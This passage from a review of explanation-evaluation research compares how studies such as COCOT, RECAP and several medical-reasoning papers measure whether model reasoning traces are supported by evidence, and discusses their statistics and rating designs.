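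Other checks in the paper make the ranking below first place look unreliable. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor for Llama, the chain of thought still gained 17.9 points, but the quoted sentence gained only 3.9 and the justification after the answer 1.6. GPT-5-mini also seems sensitive to wording. Adding the most influential word to the quoted sentence removed no evidence but cut the gain for Llama from 16.9 points to 8.9. With DeepSeek-R1, those two formats scored almost equally. The choice of sentence did affect GPT-5-mini's predictions, since random sentences gained only 4.5 points for Llama.

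In a different kind of test, Hong and Roth trained a small student model to imitate each of the three models. One version learned only from the model's answers, and the other also learned from its explanations. Neither saw explanations for the new questions it was tested on. Training on chains of thought improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points, but of Mistral by only 3.3. Training on the justifications Mistral gave after its answers improved the imitation of Mistral more, by 4.3 points. Training on quoted sentences changed the result by at most one point, so whatever helped GPT-5-mini in the main test did not help here.

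A high simulatability score does not establish any of the three kinds of support. The evidence of influence on the answer is strongest for MExGen's sentence, because the program found it by changing the passage and observing the effect. That sentence was still less useful for prediction than a chain of thought whose influence nobody had tested.

### Separating what an image shows from what it means

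Crowdworkers preferred a more structured trace to a plain chain of thought in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prompted models to answer questions about social situations in images by reasoning in three labelled stages. Under "Perception" the model describes only what is visible, under "Situation" it works out what is going on, and under "Norm" it uses social conventions to choose an answer.

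In one example, someone asks a person wearing a red mask indoors whether they are hiding from the paparazzi. The staged trace records that the person is wearing a mask that hides their identity, and ends with the interpretation that the speaker is joking and would like the mask off. The plain chain of thought links masks to going incognito and ends with the wrong interpretation, that the speaker wants the person to keep avoiding attention.

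For the human study, Park and colleagues chose 100 pairs of traces from four benchmarks, with a mix of right and wrong answers. Eighty-seven workers took part, and three judged each pair. They saw the traces side by side in random order, labelled only A and B, and rated each from 1 to 5. They preferred the staged trace 61.8% of the time and the plain one 38.2%. Agreement among them was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48.

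| Rating | Plain chain of thought | Staged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 3.29 | 3.77 | +0.48 |
| Faithfulness | 3.71 | 3.94 | +0.23 |
| Social knowledge | 3.64 | 3.82 | +0.18 |

The preference is probably real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71% even if the three judgments on each pair count as only one independent judgment. But 61.8% of 300 judgments is not a whole number, so the team presumably left some out, perhaps those from workers who chose "no preference".

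It is less clear what the workers were rewarding. On the main item, they chose which trace was more helpful for answering the question, which does not measure support. They rated coherence by how clear and logical the structure was, so a trace with three labelled stages could score well even if its argument was weak. The faithfulness item came closest to measuring evidential support, since workers judged whether the trace avoided unsupported claims, and the difference on that item was less than a quarter of a point.

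Park and colleagues also did not match the answers within each pair, so some workers may have preferred the staged trace because its answer was right. The staged prompt often produced more right answers. On VAGUE, the benchmark that includes the mask question, GPT-4o scored 67.4% with the staged prompt and 60.0% with a plain chain of thought.

### Does staging count as grounding?

Like grounded reasoning, a staged trace separates claims about the evidence from inferences, so a reader knows which sentences to compare with the image. In the refund case, a section headed "Facts" would show the manager that she needs to check "the seal was broken", but she would still have to find the record and the right line in it. Park and colleagues explain that their method only has the model describe what it sees, without detecting or marking out objects. Without a box or other pointer to the evidence,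 the staged trace is a chain of thought that is easier to check rather than fully grounded reasoning.

The team also audited the accuracy of the Perception stage, using 200 traces for each of two models on each of two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 split the text into simple claims and checked each against the image. It confirmed 88% to 92% of the claims on which it gave a definite verdict. A separate object detector looked for the things the traces named and found 72% to 86% of them. GPT-4o made an average of 6.7 claims per trace on VAGUE, with 91.9% confirmed. If errors were independent, a trace of that length would have no errors about 57% of the time. The team did not report the same audit for plain chains of thought, so the audit doesn't show that staging improved evidential support.

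Recording more of the evidence sometimes made the answers worse. Park and colleagues also tried an existing method that has the model first write a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image with their attributes and relations. On VAGUE, this method lowered the accuracy of all 12 models they tested, by 3.7 to 13.1 points compared with answering directly. On MoMentS, a benchmark about what people in video clips think and feel, GPT-4o scored 70.7% when it answered directly and 68.5% when it first described what it saw. It beat its direct score only when it used all three stages, reaching 72.3%. The same three stages lowered a small Qwen model's score on MoMentS from 49.0% to 41.2%.

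Proper visual anchors have done better on other tasks. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trained models to mark objects with points or boxes while reasoning, and found large improvements on counting and spatial questions. A grounded model with 4 billion parameters did about as well on spatial benchmarks as a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. A box obviously helps with counting cups on a table, but it may not help much with a joke about paparazzi, where the difficulty is interpreting what is plainly visible. As with VGR, these accuracy gains don't show that the boxes are in the right places.

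### Returning to the image while reasoning

A model that describes the image only at the start may lose track of it during a long chain of reasoning. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models go back to the image as they reason, then trained them to make better use of the times when they do.

When a transformer computes a new token, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of its input. Kang and colleagues measured how much of this attention went to the image at each token of the trace. What they call a "visual revisit" is a point where the amount rises above its average over the previous 16 tokens:

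rise = (attention to image now − recent average) / recent average

They count a fall as zero. If the image has recently received 10% of the attention and receives 16% for the next token, the relative rise is 0.6.

They then intervened in three models while the models answered questions from HallusionBench, which tests whether models make things up about images. In one experiment, they masked the image at the strongest revisits, so the model could not attend to it there. In the other, they took attempts that had ended in a wrong answer and boosted attention to the image where a revisit would have been expected. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

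| Intervention | At revisits | At random points |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the image | −4.8 | −1.2 |
| Boosting attention to the image | +2.9 | −0.6 |

The models evidently used what they took from the image at these moments. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because a revisit is by definition a moment of raised attention, so masking it probably removes more visual information than masking a random point. A fairer control would mask ordinary points with equally high attention. The −0.6 is also puzzling, because an attempt that has already failed cannot get worse. That figure must come from a wider set of attempts, or from reruns that would sometimes have succeeded without masking.

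These experiments tested whether the source affected the model's output, as deleting rule 2 from the shop's policy would. Unlike tests that edit a trace, they do not show whether the answer depended on what the model wrote.

The training method, RECAP, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit. RECAP instead passes credit backwards from the final answer. The credit fades along the way, but it fades less at revisits, so the steps leading up to a revisit receive more. RECAP raised accuracy on HallusionBench by 3.5 to 4.1 points over GRPO in the three models.

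Ten trained annotators then judged the traces. Each saw 100 questions with their images, and three anonymous traces per question in random order. The three traces came from separate models trained with RECAP, GRPO, and VPPO, which is another method that uses visual signals. The interface hid the correct answer. The annotators ranked the traces on how well they referred to the right parts of the image in the right order, and separately on coherence. They also rated how much they would trust the answer, from 1 to 5.

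| Measure | GRPO | VPPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first for match with the image | 14.2% | 23.7% | 62.1% |
| Ranked first for coherence | 29.4% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| Average trust | 3.18 | 3.34 | 3.87 |

With three traces, each would come first a third of the time by chance. RECAP's advantage was therefore large for the match with the image and modest for coherence, as one would hope from a method meant to improve evidential support. The annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.55 for the match with the image and 0.48 for coherence. All of them had passed a calibration test that required their rankings to agree with reference rankings by two of the paper's authors and two outside reviewers. The test would have removed careless annotators, but also anyone with a different idea of a good match.

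Three LLM judges, GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max, produced a similar result when they scored 500 traces from 1 to 5. RECAP averaged 4.08, VPPO 3.47 and GRPO 3.21. Krippendorff's alpha for the judges was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their ranking matched the human majority on 72% of items. Newer models have since overtaken all three judges.

Kang and colleagues also found that RECAP did no better than GRPO on answers of 30 tokens or fewer, since the model had little time to lose track of the image while reasoning. About 15% of RECAP's remaining errors on HallusionBench came from questions where the image contained an eye-catching but irrelevant object, such as a clock when the question was about tables. Looking at the image again doesn't help if the model focuses on that object.

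All three traces in this study were chains of thought without boxes or other anchors. The human ratings are good evidence that training can make free prose match the image more closely, but they don't measure the effect of also pointing the reader to the right region.

### Physicians as raters

It takes a physician to judge whether a test result supports a diagnosis, so several teams have had physicians rate medical reasoning without telling them which model wrote it.

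*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that learned decision rules from clinical guidelines. Two practising physicians compared its reasoning with GPT-5's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. This control is unusual, and it means the physicians could not have been rewarding a better answer. They saw the two responses in random order and judged four qualities separately. The smaller model's advantage was largest in completeness and in faithfulness to the evidence of the case, and less in the validity and clarity of the reasoning. But the two models differ in size, training and much else, so the result can't be attributed to the form of the reasoning trace. Each physician judged 20 cases, so only about 10 were judged by both.

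*MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares two versions of a system that differ only in their training rewards. One was rewarded for using evidence well, and the other only for its final answers. Physicians rated how well the cited evidence supported each version's claims on a scale from 1 to 5. The first version averaged 4.32, significantly higher than the second (p < 0.01), and agreement among the physicians was fairly good (alpha = 0.72). This fits the GRACE experiments, in which rewarding small models for faithful steps made more of their steps faithful. Both results concern how well models cite evidence, so they do not cover models that cite none.

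The design of a rating scale can determine the result of a comparison. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three clinicians assessed a system that looks up medical evidence as it works towards a diagnosis. High marks for transparency required an evidence chain "anchored to verifiable sources", so a trace in free prose could not have earned them, however sound it was. The more informative result is that the clinicians considered only 66.7% of the system's reasoning sequences free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported material), even though the system was built around access to sources.

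Small samples are another problem. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians compared 12 pairs of traces. One trace in each pair came from a plain chain of thought, and the other came from a method in which several models debate how the diagnosis would change if the findings were different. If there are no ties, one method has to win at least 10 of the 12 pairs for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The physicians also had to say which trace gave them more confidence in the diagnostic process, which is closer to plausibility than to support.

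In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), board-certified clinicians rated traces for 50 cases using a more useful set of questions. They scored each component of the argument separately, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's distinction between the data and the warrant, the rule that connects the data to the claim. In the refund case, the data would be the broken seal and the warrant would be the rule against refunds for opened software. With separate scores, an evaluator can see whether a trace fails because its facts are wrong or because the facts don't lead to the conclusion.

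### Why the results seem to conflict

Chain of thought ranked first in Hong and Roth's study and last in Park and colleagues', partly because the two studies used the term differently. Hong and Roth used it for reasoning with instructions to cite the passage, which they compared with bare quotations and brief justifications. Park and colleagues used it for unstructured reasoning about an image, which they compared with a more elaborate chain of thought.

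The studies also measured different things.

| Study | What differed between the traces | What evaluators were asked to do | Closest kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | How the explanation was made and worded | Predict the model's answer to another question | None |
| Park and colleagues | Labelled stages or plain prose | Choose the more helpful trace | None, though one of the ratings comes close to evidential |
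| Kang and colleagues | How the model was trained | Rank traces by how well they match the image | Evidential |
| *MedGuideX* | The whole model | Compare evidence, validity, completeness and clarity | Evidential and inferential |
| *MedAgent-R1* | What the training rewarded | Rate whether cited evidence supports the claims | Evidential |

These measures can rank the same two traces in opposite orders. Suppose again that the shop's model refuses every software refund. One trace reads, "The shop never gives refunds for software." The other cites rules 2 and 3 and the broken seal. The policy doesn't ban all software refunds, so the second trace scores higher when checked against the file. But the first trace leads to better predictions. When the next customer brings back a sealed box, a manager who read the first trace will correctly expect another refusal, while one who read the second will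 expect the model to approve the refund. A survey of the staff could favour either trace, depending on how many of them open the file.
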